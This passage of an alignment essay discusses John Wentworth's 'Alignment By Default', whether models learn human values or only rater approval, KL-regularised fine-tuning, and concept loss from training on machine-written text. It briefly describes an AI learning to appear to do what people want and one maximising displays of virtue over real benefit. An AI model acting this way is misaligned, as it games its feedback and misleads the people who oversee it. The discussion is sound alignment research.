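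If a translation existed but was very long in the system's internal terms, developers would need extreme precision to get it right. Wentworth thinks it would be reasonable to estimate a 99% chance of disaster in such a world. He thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction.

### Could a model acquire human values by default?

*Alignment By Default* describes how AI might turn out well without any special effort by its developers. In Wentworth's first example, a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but the trees would be hard to find in a list of molecules. In neural networks trained for prediction, a single unit or a simple combination of units often responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this is because a network doesn't have the capacity to track every molecule, so it keeps a summary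 of the information that is relevant far away. He thought there was about a 70% chance that networks would come to represent human values in a similarly simple way.

Developers would then train the network further on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. Wentworth hoped the network would use the concept of human values it already had, since that would be an easy way to get good ratings. But it might learn to predict the raters instead. People sometimes approve of a bad answer because it sounds confident, so the concept of what raters approve of fits the data better than the concept of what is good.

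Wentworth suggested that noisy data might prevent this. The data would need enough noise to hide the difference between approval and values, but not so much that the network couldn't learn that the ratings were related to values. He warned that there might be no amount of noise that meets both requirements.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers as good or bad, and for 20 answers their approval differs from what their values would imply. For another 300, approval and values agree, but rating by politeness, a simpler concept, would give a different result. Some ratings are then flipped at random. The table shows the average evidence from the ratings in bits, each of which doubles the odds.

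| Answers rated | Ratings flipped | Evidence for approval over values | Evidence for values over politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 76 bits | 1,147 bits |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.6 bits | 8.7 bits |
| 10,000 | 45% | 5.8 bits | 87 bits |

With 1,000 ratings and 45% of them flipped, the data favour values over politeness by about 400 to 1, but approval over values by only 1.5 to 1. If the concept of values were a little easier for the network to use, the network might well learn that one. With ten times as many ratings, the odds in favour of approval rise to about 55 to 1. Collecting more feedback would therefore make the network more likely to learn approval, which is the wrong concept, unless the feedback also got noisier.

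Wentworth gave this second step a 10 to 20% chance of working if the first one did. He put the chance for the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was a system that had learned to appear to do what people want.

He later wrote that nearly everyone he had talked to about *Alignment By Default* had missed the distinction between human values and the inputs to those values. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He is much less confident that the values themselves are, because they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. On this view, a model could understand the things a moral argument is about without learning the values needed to judge it.

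The commenter who gave the power outlet example points out that a language model doesn't need natural abstractions to learn what people mean by "human values", because it can learn this from how people use the phrase in text. But the commenter expects that concept to be full of contradictions. An AI that maximised "human values" in the sense people use in the average YouTube video might produce a lot of public displays of virtue and little improvement in anyone's life.

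Reporting bias affects what people write about their values. They write about them when they argue, advertise or tell others off. They seldom record that they returned a neighbour's ladder or let someone finish a sentence. A model can learn about such ordinary decency from novels and letters, but a concept of values built from explicit statements about them would underweight it.

### Do inherited concepts survive later training?

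Most current models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. Some developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, r(y) the answer's reward, and β the strength of the penalty. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the best new probabilities are proportional to

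π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β).

Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original proportions. Suppose a model writes a certain proof in textbook terms 90% of the time and in its own shorthand 10% of the time. If a proof checker accepts both versions, training does not change these percentages. If the shorthand earns one extra point of reward, perhaps because it leads to fewer mistakes, and β is 0.25, the shorthand's share rises to 86%.

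A model tends to keep the human way of expressing something where the wording doesn't affect the reward, and can quickly lose it where another way earns more. Without the penalty, the wording can drift even where it doesn't affect the reward. However, the formula describes only what a model writes, and its internal representations might change more or less than its answers do.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that later training can move a model's concepts toward or away from people's. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models with such training matched people's associations somewhat less well, while Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini matched people much better after they trained it on human ratings. Neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on machine-scored tasks, where models have the most freedom to develop concepts that no writer has used.

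Training on machine-written text could also change which concepts survive. In a simple case, each model in a series is trained only on text by the one before, the corpus stays the same size, and every model mentions an idea as often, on average, as its training text did. An idea that appears once in the first corpus then has a 37% chance of disappearing after one generation and an 84% chance of disappearing within ten. An idea that appears 100 times independently is almost certain to last through all ten.

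In practice, developers mix in human writing, which slows or prevents this loss. But the ideas most at risk are those that few people wrote about, so machine-written text would tend to exaggerate the selection that human writers had already made. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that the models they tested resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so taking text from several models may not restore much variety.

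Developers can also use machine-written text to counteract the selection. They can ask a model to write down obvious facts that people leave out, such as that most bananas are yellow, as long as the model has already worked them out. Someone has to observe the facts that neither the corpus nor the instructions contain, or give the model a camera or another instrument to observe them.
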